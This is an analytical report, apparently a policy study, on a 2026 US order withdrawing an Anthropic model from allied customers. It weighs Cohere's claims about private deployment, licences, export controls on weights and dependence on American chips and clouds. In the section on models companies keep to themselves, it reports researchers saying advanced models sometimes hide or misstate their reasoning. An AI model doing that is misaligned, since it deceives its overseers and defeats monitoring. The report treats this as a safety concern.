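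OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, but it still had to hold back GPT-5.6. The government most likely intervened with both companies because of what their models could do. Its bad relations with Anthropic are probably why Anthropic got a binding order within hours while OpenAI got a negotiated delay. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, expected customers to conclude that future models from OpenAI and Google carried the same risk of being cut off.

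Choosing a supplier on good terms with the White House could reduce a customer's risk, but only a little, because an election or a contract dispute can change that relationship and a foreign customer has no influence over either.

### Weaponized interdependence

European politicians feared what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence." In a 2019 article of that name in the journal *International Security*, they argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A government with legal power over a hub, and with agencies able to use that power, can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Their examples include SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, which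 cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

A chokepoint gives its owner leverage even if the owner seldom uses it. A country that knows its hospitals run on American models may give way in an argument over tariffs before anyone mentions the models. Chattopadhyay makes a similar point by comparing frontier AI companies to the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison is exaggerated, because tankers have few other routes out of the Persian Gulf, while Fable 5's customers could switch to a rival model.

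The June order fits part of the theory. Anthropic is a hub, the Commerce Department already had the legal means to act, and foreigners lost access. But coercion also involves a demand. When China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, it wanted leverage in trade talks with the United States. Lutnick asked nothing of Canada or Germany in return for access to Fable 5, and the concessions he obtained came from Anthropic. The order therefore showed that Washington has a chokepoint, but Washington did not use it to pressure allies in this case.

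Some of what followed looks more like bargaining. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the AI restrictions as part of a transactional approach in which the White House values allies for their help in the AI race. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains and critical minerals, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. Axios does not report that they joined in exchange for access.

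The motive matters because it affects what customers should expect next. A government acting on security fears will mostly restrict the newest and most capable models, and an ally can't prevent that by making concessions. A government trying to pressure an ally could cut off any service, including older ones that thousands of companies rely on, and time the cut-off to a trade dispute. The June order is evidence of the first danger. The second remains possible, but the order is weak evidence of how likely it is.

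The American government also has a reason to use its power rarely. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Chorzempa made the same argument about export controls in general, saying they encourage other suppliers to develop. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, doubted that anyone had weighed this risk in June. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), he said the order showed that decision-makers no longer cared about the strategy behind their own programme for promoting American AI abroad.

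### American policy from July to December

After June, the administration focused on reviewing models before release. The White House finished the voluntary framework promised in the 2 June executive order by its deadline in early August, but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the government's 30-day review, developers must limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs.

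Allies learned little about how the framework would treat them. It allows "trusted partners" to see models early, but it was unclear whether a foreign government could be one. When reporters asked, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The exact threshold for review is classified. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. RUSI contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, a published law that specifies when the regulator may demand access to a model.

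Early review is probably an improvement for foreign customers. If officials object before release, customers get the model late, which is easier to plan for than losing it on a Friday evening. But Fable 5 was banned even though it had been reviewed early.

The department did impose further export restrictions, but on chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials feared that the chips would be diverted. It also restricts overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Companies with headquarters in the United States can still send chips to their own operations in the five countries if the required reports are made, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department released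 the rule only four days before it took effect. Nobody lost access to a model because of the rule, but it is another case of Washington changing the terms for friendly countries at short notice and treating American companies better than local ones.

Allies also received some encouragement. Anthropic and the administration continued with Project Glasswing, which the company had said would bring Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. An EU delegation went to the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on technology, which was expected to cover frontier models. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the chip rule, said the country was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. None of these steps prevents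 Washington from cutting off a model, and Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the June restrictions.

### One episode or a pattern?

Frosst spoke of a country that cuts off access "every now and again". By early December, there had been one withdrawal of models already in use and one delayed launch. Commerce does not appear to have ordered any other released model offline. The June order was the only known cut-off of this kind to reach allied countries in the about six years since OpenAI began selling hosted access to GPT-3 in 2020. Joseph Hoefer, who advises companies on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said soon after the order that it could be a one-off, and so far it has been.

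Frosst's phrase is therefore too strong as a description of what has happened. Such orders have been rare, but that is only limited reassurance because conditions changed in 2026. Officials now believe that some models are dangerous enough to restrict, they have found a way to restrict them within hours, and each new generation of models will be more capable than the one that alarmed them. A second order is more likely than one would expect from six quiet years, though nobody can reliably estimate how likely.

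Customers can decide what to do without a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose a company puts the chance of another 18-day cut-off at 10% a year. On average, it would lose its preferred model for 1.8 days a year, which an advertising agency can ignore. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients to treat first would care much more about the worst case than the average, and should have a fallback even if the chance were 1%. A narrower version of the premise is still true. Washington can withdraw the newest American models at short notice, and it has kept the means to do so again.

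### Models that companies keep to themselves

Customers can also miss out on the best American models without a government order. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing their strongest models. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, which makes them hard to monitor. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

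OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

No assurance from Washington would remove this risk, because the companies decide whether to release their models. It differs from the risk Frosst described, because withholding a new model takes nothing away from existing customers and would affect American and Canadian hospitals alike. But it could widen the gap between the AI companies and everyone else. Mills reports one idea in which the companies would keep their strongest models to themselves and sell outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then depend on hosted access even more than they do now, because a company that thought a model too dangerous to release would be unlikely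 to give them its weights.

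## Can a model on the customer's own machines be switched off?

The second premise of Cohere's case is its promise of "no risk of external shutdown". This promise doesn't depend on Cohere being Canadian, because an American company could also make it if its models ran on the customer's own machines. Whether the promise is true depends on how the software works, what the licence says and what export law covers.

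### How a request reaches the model

Suppose doctors at a German hospital use a language model to summarise patient records. With hosted access, the hospital's software sends each request, with an access key, over the internet to the supplier or a cloud company. Machines there check the key and the account. They may also run the request through filters, as Anthropic did with its classifiers for Fable 5. The model then writes the summary, and the machines send it back.

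The supplier can intervene at each of these steps, so the hospital in effect needs permission for every summary. The supplier can cancel the key, close the account, block the request or substitute a different model. A government can order the supplier or the cloud company to do any of this.

Private deployment puts most of these steps inside the hospital. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment* guide, a customer receives a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages that hold a model and the software that runs it. The hospital's technicians use the key to download the containers. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* explains that they can then copy the files to a network with no internet connection. A doctor's request then goes over the hospital's own network to a server in the building, and the answer comes back the same way.

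Cohere or a government can still intervene before the download by refusing the key, and again whenever the hospital wants an update. Once the model is installed, nobody outside can block a request unless the package contains something that stops it, such as an expiry date. Cohere's instructions require the licence key only for downloading and mention no check while the model runs, though there could still be one. Gomez told Nolan that Cohere has no remote access to disconnected systems and cannot revoke service. A buyer could test for a hidden timer by disconnecting the machines and setting their clocks to a date after the contract ends.

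### What Cohere sells

Cohere offers its models in several ways, and some of them give no more protection than Fable 5's customers had.

| Offer | Where the model runs | If the supplier cuts the customer off |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's hosted service, or a cloud marketplace | Machines run by Cohere or a cloud company | Stops at once |
| Model Vault | Dedicated machines managed by Cohere | Stops at once |
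| Private cloud installation | The customer's account with a cloud company such as Amazon | Keeps running while the cloud company keeps the account open |
| Installation on the customer's premises, including air-gapped systems | The customer's own machines | Keeps running, but the licence may require the customer to stop |
| Command A+ open weights | Any suitable machines | Keeps running, and the licence continues |

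Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025), which covers its ordinary hosted service, allows the company to suspend access "at any time, for any reason", including a regulator's demand. A customer who left Anthropic for this service would be technically just as exposed to a shutoff, but by a Canadian supplier instead of an American one.

Although Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* describes Model Vault under the heading "Sovereign inference", the service is hosted access because Cohere manages the machines. Cohere launched it in January 2026. Each customer gets separate machines and chooses whether its models run in the United States, the European Union or Canada.

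An encrypted vault prevents even Cohere and the cloud provider from reading the customer's requests, but it doesn't stop anyone from shutting the service down. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, encrypted vaults run only in the United States so far, with the EU and Canada "coming soon". A German hospital that wanted the most private version would therefore have to send its requests to the United States.

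Customers can also combine the two approaches. Cohere's *Model Vault with North* describes running North, the company's workplace platform, on the customer's network while a vault supplies the model. If Cohere closed the vault, the hospital would still have its data and its AI agents, but the agents would have no model until the hospital connected another.

The open-weight model is Command A+, which Cohere released on 20 May 2026, just over three weeks before the June order. Anyone can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence from Hugging Face, an American site for sharing AI models. It has 218 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, but uses only about 25 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. Cohere says a compressed version can run on two of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a large hospital could run it on its own machines.

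### What the licence allows

A customer who installs Cohere's commercial software doesn't own it. Cohere's Client License Agreement, last updated in July 2026, gives customers who buy its products through a reseller a "revocable" licence. When the licence ends, the customer must stop using the software immediately and delete it within five days, and Cohere can ask for written confirmation.

Cohere can end the agreement if the customer becomes insolvent, or breaks an important term and doesn't put it right within 14 days. It can also suspend or end access if it "reasonably determines" that use may violate export-control or sanctions laws, including American, Canadian, British and European ones. Customers may not use the products in a list of restricted countries that includes China and Russia, and Cohere can add a country by notifying them. Cohere may also build in "measures designed to verify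 or prevent unauthorized or illegal use". This would permit a timer, although Cohere's technical instructions don't mention one.

These terms don't contradict Gomez's statement to Nolan, because a customer can lose the right to use a program and still be able to run it. But the terms make "no risk of external shutdown" too strong a claim, since a legal duty to delete its software could harm a hospital even if nobody can delete the software remotely.

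Larger customers may get better terms. Those who buy a private installation directly from Cohere sign their own contracts, and Cohere's published terms include no standard agreement for them. A government ministry could negotiate a licence that Cohere can't withdraw during a fixed term. A small hospital that buys through a reseller will probably have to accept something close to the published terms.

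Command A+ is different because its Apache licence is perpetual and the copyright permission is irrevocable. Users may copy, change and redistribute the model, and Cohere can't demand it back. But Cohere's commercial terms apply when it supplies the same model as part of a paid installation. A hospital that had paid for one would therefore be wise to download the public copy too, while it is available.

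### How export law treats weights

Private deployment abroad is more exposed to export controls than hosted access is. The main legal objection to the June order was that using a model over the internet exports nothing, because the weights stay where they are. A company that installs a model abroad sends the weights there. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for American export controls, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. A government would therefore have a stronger legal case for stopping a new installation than the Commerce Department had in June.

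The United States briefly had a general rule on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a new category of controlled technology for the weights of certain advanced closed models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not export these weights to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Elsewhere, only companies based in the most trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

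The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Cohere's models probably took far less computing power to train than the threshold. CEOInterviews reports that Frosst has said the company trains competitive models with a hundredth of the computing power its rivals use.

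The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That removed the general control on weights, but Commerce can still send an individual company a letter like Lutnick's.

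American jurisdiction over a Canadian company's weights is less certain. US export law covers some foreign-made products that contain American technology or were made with it, and the Diffusion Rule had added provisions on foreign-made items. An American order against a Cohere model would have to rely on a connection like this, such as the chips used to train the model.

Canada's Export and Import Permits Act lets the federal cabinet put technology on a control list and require a permit to send it abroad. Ottawa does not appear to have used the act to restrict a language model, but Cohere would have to obey if it did.

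Published weights are much harder to control. American regulations exempt software that its maker has already made widely available. Canadian controls on technology with both civilian and military uses generally exempt software in the public domain, which in export law can include free downloads that are still under copyright. There is also a practical obstacle, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A government could order Hugging Face to remove Command A+, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

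China's draft AI export controls, from October 2026, make a similar distinction by exempting open-source technology that is already public. They also show that the United States isn't the only country prepared to restrict AI exports. A customer who wants private deployment should therefore get the files before any dispute.

### Four ways to lose a supplier

Suppose the German hospital bought North and a Cohere model through a reseller, on the published terms, and runs both on its own disconnected servers. It could lose its supplier in four ways.

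If Washington issued an order against the model, a hospital running it on its own disconnected machines would still get its summaries that evening. A hospital that used a vault in the United States, or a private installation on Amazon's cloud, could lose service at once because the order could go to the company that runs the machines. Cohere could later withdraw the disconnected hospital's licence if it decided that American law applied, and it might be reluctant to refuse the order because it relies on American chips and data centres. The hospital could also stop receiving new versions.

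An order from Ottawa would be more serious, because Cohere could not argue that it was outside Canadian jurisdiction. Downloads, updates and technical support could stop immediately. So could Model Vault, even for customers who had chosen the EU region, since Cohere manages those machines too. The installed model would keep working, and an export permit requirement would not by itself apply to a copy that had already left Canada. But Ottawa might also press Cohere to withdraw the licence, and the hospital would then have to delete the software or use it unlawfully. The agreement sends most disputes to courts in Toronto, but it lets Cohere seek an injunction elsewhere to protect its intellectual property, so a German judge might have to decide whether a hospital must stop using the software because of Canadian policy.

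If Cohere ended the contract itself, the software would still work, but the hospital would immediately lose the right to use North and the commercial copy of the model, and would have five days to delete them. A hospital with a public copy of Command A+ could keep using that model, but it would have to replace North, which isn't open source. Its technicians would need to reconnect the model to the patient records system, which could take weeks if they had not prepared.

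In the mildest case, Cohere stops sending updates. Under the agreement it "may" provide them, so the hospital has no right to them. The model would keep summarising records as before, but over time security flaws would go unfixed, and new servers might not work with the old software. The published licence also forbids customers to modify the products, and it counts patches and bug fixes as modifications. The hospital could therefore lawfully repair the software itself only if the reseller's terms allowed it or if it used the Apache copy of the model.

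In all four cases, the disconnected hospital has longer to react than Fable 5's users had. It might have five days if it lost its licence, or a year or more if it lost only updates.

### An installed model gets old

The main objection to private deployment is that customers keep the model they have but have no right to its successors. Command A+ is already out of date. Its training data stops at 1 April 2025, more than a year before its release and 20 months before December 2026, so it doesn't include this year's drug approvals.

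The hospital can partly solve this. Cohere's models can base an answer on documents supplied with the question, so the hospital's software could find the current treatment guideline and give it to the model. This keeps the facts up to date, but it doesn't make an old model reason as well as a new one.

How much that matters depends on the job. A discharge letter in 2028 will look much like one in 2026, so a model that writes good ones now will still write good ones then. The hospital will miss improvements, but its patients won't be worse off than before. A security team would lose more, because attackers will be using newer models.

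The objection therefore limits what customers can expect from private deployment, but it doesn't refute Cohere's claim about shutdowns. Customers with an installed model can keep using it for the work it can already do, but they can still lose access to frontier models, as Fable 5's customers did in June.

A government that withheld new versions would also have less leverage than one that could turn off a working system, because the hospital could test a replacement while the old model kept running.

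### To a German buyer, Canada is foreign too

Frosst warned against depending on one country, and a German hospital that relies on Cohere for every new version depends on Canada. Running the model on the hospital's own machines removes that dependence for the installed version but not for later ones. Canada and Germany are close allies, but the June order also applied to America's close allies.

Cohere's merger with the German company Aleph Alpha may help. The two companies signed their agreement in September, and in November Cohere listed it among the deals it had completed in 2026. Cohere says the combined company plans to have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto, and research centres in both countries. If Ottawa blocked exports from Toronto, engineers in Germany might be able to keep supporting German customers, provided they already had the weights and the legal right to use them. But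 a second headquarters also gives the German government direct power over the company, so a Canadian customer could now lose updates because of a decision in Berlin.

The published licence still places customers under Ontario law. It also lets Cohere transfer the contract to any company without the customer's consent, so a hospital that chose Cohere because it wasn't American could end up with an American supplier. A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask for German law, a fixed term and a veto over any transfer. Cohere could agree to all of that, but it would still have to obey a Canadian export order.

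## How much does Cohere itself depend on the United States?

The third premise of Cohere's case is that the company itself is free of the dependence on the United States that it offers to protect customers from. Critics rejected this well before the June order. *Cohere Is Canada's Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (Sobowale, 2025), an article in the Canadian magazine The Walrus, pointed to the company's American data-centre partner and its work with Palantir, a data analytics company that serves US military and intelligence agencies.

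Cohere depends on the United States in almost every part of its business. But an American order would affect some parts within hours and others only after years, and a customer running an installed model might not notice. The times below are rough estimates.

| Layer | American supplier or owner | What Washington could block | When Cohere's customers would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD | New shipments | After a year or more, as new models fell behind |
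| Data centres | CoreWeave, Boost Run | Cohere's use of their machines | Within hours for any service running there, otherwise when the next model came late |
| Cloud services | Google and smaller software suppliers | Cohere's ordinary hosted service | The same day |
| Capital | Nvidia, AMD and others | New American investment | After years, if ever |
| Staff | Cohere's employees in San Francisco | Sharing technology with colleagues in Toronto | After some months |
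| Customers | American companies and agencies | Purchases by the US government | Probably never |

### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Cohere relies mainly on Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 it also made its Command models run on chips from AMD, which is both an investor in Cohere and a customer, according to *Cohere hits $7B valuation a month after its last raise* (2025). Having a second supplier helps if Nvidia runs short of chips or raises its prices, but not if the US government restricts access to American chips, because both companies are American.

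Both companies design their chips in the United States and have the most advanced ones made mainly by TSMC in Taiwan, so a chip can go from Taiwan to Canada without entering the United States. American export law can still cover it under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with certain American software, technology or machines. Chip designers use American software to lay out circuits, and TSMC's factories use American machines to build them. A separate test covers foreign products in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually 25%.

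In 2020 the United States applied the direct product rule to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Buying from a chip designer in another allied country would probably not avoid the rule, because the factory making the chips would use much the same machines.

The rule applies only to countries and companies that the Commerce Department names, and so far it has mostly named China, Russia and their companies. Canada was not among the five countries in the November 2026 chip rule either. But the department can extend its rules without asking Congress, and it could write to Nvidia directly, as it did in 2025 about products bound for China.

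### Installed chips and new ones

A ban on shipments would not stop chips already in use. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and a machine with no internet connection could not receive a shutdown command anyway. A German hospital that had bought two Nvidia chips to run Command A+ would keep summarising patient records for years after a ban. It would eventually need spare parts and updates to Nvidia's software, so a careful buyer would keep a spare machine.

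A ban would affect Cohere sooner than the hospital, because Cohere needs new chips to train better models and serve more customers. Its next large Canadian cluster, in Merritt, British Columbia, was due to start operating between late 2026 and early 2027, according to Rallies' *HIVE Digital Secures $220 Million AI Cloud Contract*. If a ban came before the chips arrived, Cohere would have to keep using its older machines while American rivals bought new ones. If Frosst is right that Cohere trains competitive models with a hundredth of its rivals' computing power, it could manage for longer than most companies, but it would still fall behind.

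Washington can also regulate how people use chips after delivery, as the November rule does for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. If Washington made a similar rule against Cohere, a Canadian operator could still run its chips for Cohere, but might then be unable to buy more Nvidia chips.

Cohere's dependence on American chips is therefore a serious objection to its long-term promises, but a weak one to its claim about installed models. A government that relied on Cohere for competitive models over the next decade, whatever Washington did, would need American chips throughout.

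### The data centre in Cambridge, Ontario

Critics have complained most about a data centre that Canadian taxpayers helped pay for. Ottawa announced up to C$240 million for Cohere in December 2024 and completed the agreement in March 2025. The Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund* statement puts the whole project at C$725 million, so the public share is about a third. The money helps Cohere buy computing power in Cambridge, Ontario. Cohere is the data centre's anchor tenant, the large customer whose commitment makes a new building worthwhile.

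CoreWeave, an American company based in New Jersey, built and operates the facility, which uses Nvidia chips. Baxtel's *CoreWeave*, a directory entry for the site, adds that CoreWeave leases it from Related Digital, another American company. Ownership records link the property to TowerBrook, a private equity firm with offices in New York and London.

Geoff Gordon, who runs the Calgary cloud company Denvr Dataworks, was disappointed that federal money would "flow to a US company, which is just ridiculous." His company competes with CoreWeave, so he had an interest in objecting. Sobowale found that the agreement had not required Cohere to choose a Canadian supplier. She named ThinkOn and Cerio as possible alternatives but acknowledged that neither used the same technology as CoreWeave.

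Frosst said Cohere had not been training its models in Canada because it couldn't get enough computing power there, and that it had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. In *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* (Hemmadi, 2025), a senior official gave two more reasons for the deal: Cohere was the only Canadian AI company large enough to justify a new building by itself, and the project would attract foreign investment. The official expected the deal to be a one-off, with later money going to projects in which Canadian companies supplied the computing power.

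These are good reasons for wanting a data centre in Ontario. But being in Ontario does not make it much safer from an American order, because Washington could tell CoreWeave itself to stop serving Cohere. Ottawa could resist by using Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act, which lets the attorney general forbid companies in Canada from obeying certain foreign measures. The government used it in the 1990s against the American embargo on Cuba. CoreWeave would then have to break either American or Canadian law, and Cohere could lose access to its machines while the dispute was being settled.

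Ottawa has since become stricter about who receives such money. In November 2026 it expanded its AI Compute Access Fund, which helps companies pay for computing power. *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the C$1 billion fund will cover up to 80% of eligible costs from Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled providers. *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026) notes that a provider must also be incorporated in Canada and must run its machines and process and store data there. Geist, a Canadian law professor, thinks even this definition falls short on control of data.

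CoreWeave would fail the ownership test, so the new rules address Gordon's complaint. But public money can still reach American companies indirectly, because a Canadian provider will probably spend much of its budget on Nvidia chips.

### Cohere's American clouds

Customers who use Cohere's hosted service are the most exposed to US orders. Cohere says in its trust centre, where it answers customers' security questions, that its servers are in Google's cloud in the central United States, and adds, "We do not use servers outside of the US." That answer is undated and can't apply to Model Vault, a dedicated service that customers can place in Canada or the European Union. But if Washington sent Google an order, customers of the ordinary hosted service could lose access that same evening, as Fable 5's users did.

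The trust centre also lists eight smaller American suppliers, for jobs such as sending email and tracking errors. Cohere could probably replace any one of them in days or weeks, but losing all eight and Google at once would be much harder to recover from.

In October 2026, four months after the June order, Cohere signed another large contract with an American cloud company. Boost Run will supply dedicated machines worth US$525.6 million from the second quarter of 2027, and each rack is under contract for about five years. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* reports that the companies have not said which data centres they will use, but all the locations it names for Boost Run are in the United States. Cohere can cancel and recover its prepayments if Boost Run has not delivered a minimum amount of equipment by 15 July 2027.

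The contract is hard to reconcile with Frosst's advice. In October 2025 he said that countries should have their own AI models and infrastructure, because America had shown it would turn off access to technology for political reasons (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere and Mistral see the upside*). Cohere may have needed more machines than Canada could offer. A company short of computing power will certainly fall behind its competitors, and it has to weigh that against the risk that an American order will cut off its access.

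Training in the United States would create a further legal problem, because American export law covers technology located in the country, whoever owns it. If Cohere trained a model in Texas, sending the weights to Toronto would be an export, and the Commerce Department could order Cohere not to send them. Cohere could reduce this risk by copying the weights to Canada at regular intervals during training, so that it would lose weeks of work instead of the whole model if it received such an order.

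### Investors, staff and American customers

Cohere has raised most of its capital outside Canada, although Canadian investors such as the pension manager PSP have also backed it. Nvidia supplies Cohere's chips and owns a stake in the company, the size of which does not appear to be public. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) lists Nvidia among the backers of October's financing round, alongside the Canadian government and Germany's Schwarz Group.

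Frosst denies that foreign money makes Cohere less sovereign. He said in May that it had given the company "roots into the rest of the world", and that investors' connections had helped it win customers in other countries. This is a good argument for raising money abroad, but it doesn't address the worry that owners can influence a company. How much influence they have depends on their votes, board seats and contracts.

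Cohere's shareholders can't switch off a model in a customer's building, and the US government can't recall money that Cohere has already spent. American investors could refuse to provide more, but Cohere would have time to look elsewhere. The greater danger is that an American company might buy Cohere and bring all of it under American control. Potter reports that the Canadian government's investment in October came with a promise that Cohere would stay Canadian.

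Cohere also has many employees and customers in the United States. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (October 2025) described the company as co-headquartered in Toronto and San Francisco. An American order could forbid staff in San Francisco to share their work with colleagues in Toronto, which would delay new models without affecting installed ones. Cohere can also be sued in American courts. Fourteen publishers, including the Toronto Star, have sued it there over the use of their articles in training, and in November 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case.

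If American agencies stopped buying from Cohere, a Canadian bank would lose nothing directly. But a company that wants American government contracts has a reason to cooperate with Washington even when the law doesn't require it. Critics see Cohere's relationship with Palantir this way, since it could help Cohere reach government clients. Frosst said he was unfamiliar with Palantir's work and comfortable with any company using Cohere's technology within its terms of use, which prohibit creating weapons.

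In November 2026, Cohere said it expected to create more than 1,500 additional jobs in Canada by 2031, about 1,000 of them technical. It also expected its Canadian spending on research and infrastructure to total more than C$4 billion between 2024 and 2031, including money it had already spent.

### The Bell and Hypertec partnership

On 18 June, six days after the order, Cohere announced a deal that replaces some American suppliers with Canadian ones. Bell, the telecom company, provides the network and the building in Merritt. Buzz HPC, part of Vancouver's HIVE Digital, runs the computing cluster, and Hypertec of Montreal makes the servers. Cohere is the customer, and governments and businesses will be able to use its models on the cluster. Bell's *Landmark deal to further advance sovereign AI in Canada* (2026) says the partners also want to support research on new models.

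The contract is worth about US$220 million over three years and covers 2,304 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Energy Mag's *HIVE Signs $220M AI Cloud Deal With Bell, Cohere* (2026). That is roughly US$73 million a year, less than the roughly US$105 million a year for Cohere's newer American contract with Boost Run.

Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, called the arrangement "fully domestic" and "fully sovereign". That is nearly true of the data centre and cloud layers, because Washington would have no American operator to give orders to, unlike in Cambridge. Hemmadi (2026) points out in *Cohere turns to Bell’s AI alliance for more Canadian compute capacity* that it is not true of the chips. A ban on new Nvidia chips would leave Merritt running but unable to expand. The site is also small. Bibic expected the expansion to be about the size of Bell's existing 6.5-megawatt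 facilities there, whereas the Saskatchewan data centre where Bell is providing space to CoreWeave is 300 megawatts.

### The Aleph Alpha merger

Cohere is in effect the buyer in its deal with Aleph Alpha, though the companies call it a merger. A source familiar with the deal told BetaKit so in April (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Aleph Alpha's shareholders will get only about 10% of the combined company, which fits that description. The combined company keeps the Cohere name and Gomez as chief executive. Aleph Alpha's Ilhan Scheer becomes chief operating officer and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach chief research officer.

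The merger brings in Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets and a shareholder in Aleph Alpha. Schwarz promised to invest €500 million in the combined company. Schwarz's technology division, Schwarz Digits, has a cloud service called StackIt, where the companies plan to offer Cohere's products.

StackIt had four data centres in Germany and Austria in September. Schwarz is building a 240-megawatt data centre in Lübbenau, eastern Germany, that could eventually reach 1.1 gigawatts, and is considering capacity in Canada, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Cohere’s new backer Schwarz Digits is exploring compute capacity in Canada*. If Cohere gets a large share of this capacity, it will have a real alternative to Google and Boost Run.

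The merger therefore changes four layers by adding German capital, German staff, European customers and a non-American cloud company. It leaves the chip layer much as it was, because Schwarz will also need advanced AI chips and the leading suppliers are American. Cohere's July deal with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, has the same limit. Humain promised at least 50 megawatts of processing power, but Saudi Arabia has needed American licences to import advanced AI chips.

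### Can allies share the layers?

Gomez accepts that no ordinary country can own all of this. Nolan cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power. Gomez wants democracies to find "multiple partners for those layers" and pool their money, so that one country might supply data centres and another models.

Michael Pelosi, who runs Cohere's Canadian business, made a similar argument in September, when he appeared with John Weigelt of Microsoft. *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question* (Potter, 2026) reports that both said Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control and not try to build everything. Frosst made the same argument with his comparison to a nuclear plant that uses imported components.

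Sharing works well for data centres and clouds. If Google cut Cohere off, the company could move its hosted service to Merritt or to StackIt, provided it had reserved enough machines and practised the move. Sharing works badly for chips, because no ally sells a full replacement for Nvidia's best products that is free of American technology.

Allies have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Nvidia can't produce its best chips without Taiwan's TSMC. A complete American ban on chip exports to allies would invite retaliation and cost Nvidia sales, so it is unlikely. But this bargaining power gives Cohere no legal protection if Washington decides to restrict one company.

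Frosst's comparison also depends on how long the imported part lasts. Chips usually work for several years, so Canada and its allies could prepare for a ban by stockpiling them. But they can't stockpile chips that Nvidia hasn't designed yet, and Cohere's competitors would train their next models on those.

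## Are Cohere's models a substitute for what was withdrawn?

The fourth premise of Cohere's case is that its models are good enough for the work. Cohere's leading model, Command A+, is much weaker than both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the older Anthropic model that customers could use throughout the ban. But a lot of office work doesn't need the best model.

### Scores on one index

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines AI models' results on a set of tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. On 27 October, it replaced several tests with harder ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so earlier and later scores are on different scales. Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, scored 66 on the old scale in September. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists it at 50 on what appears to be the new scale.

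| Model | Open weights? | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command A+ | Yes | 37 (20 May) | 6 (after 27 October) |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 64.9 (9 June), 62 (1 September) | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 66 (1 September) | 50 (after 27 October) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | – | 65 (November) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | – | 58 (27 October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | – | 57 (27 October) |
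| Gemini 4 Argon | No | – | 50 (27 October) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, since November | – | 46 (27 October) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | Yes | – | 32 (27 October) |
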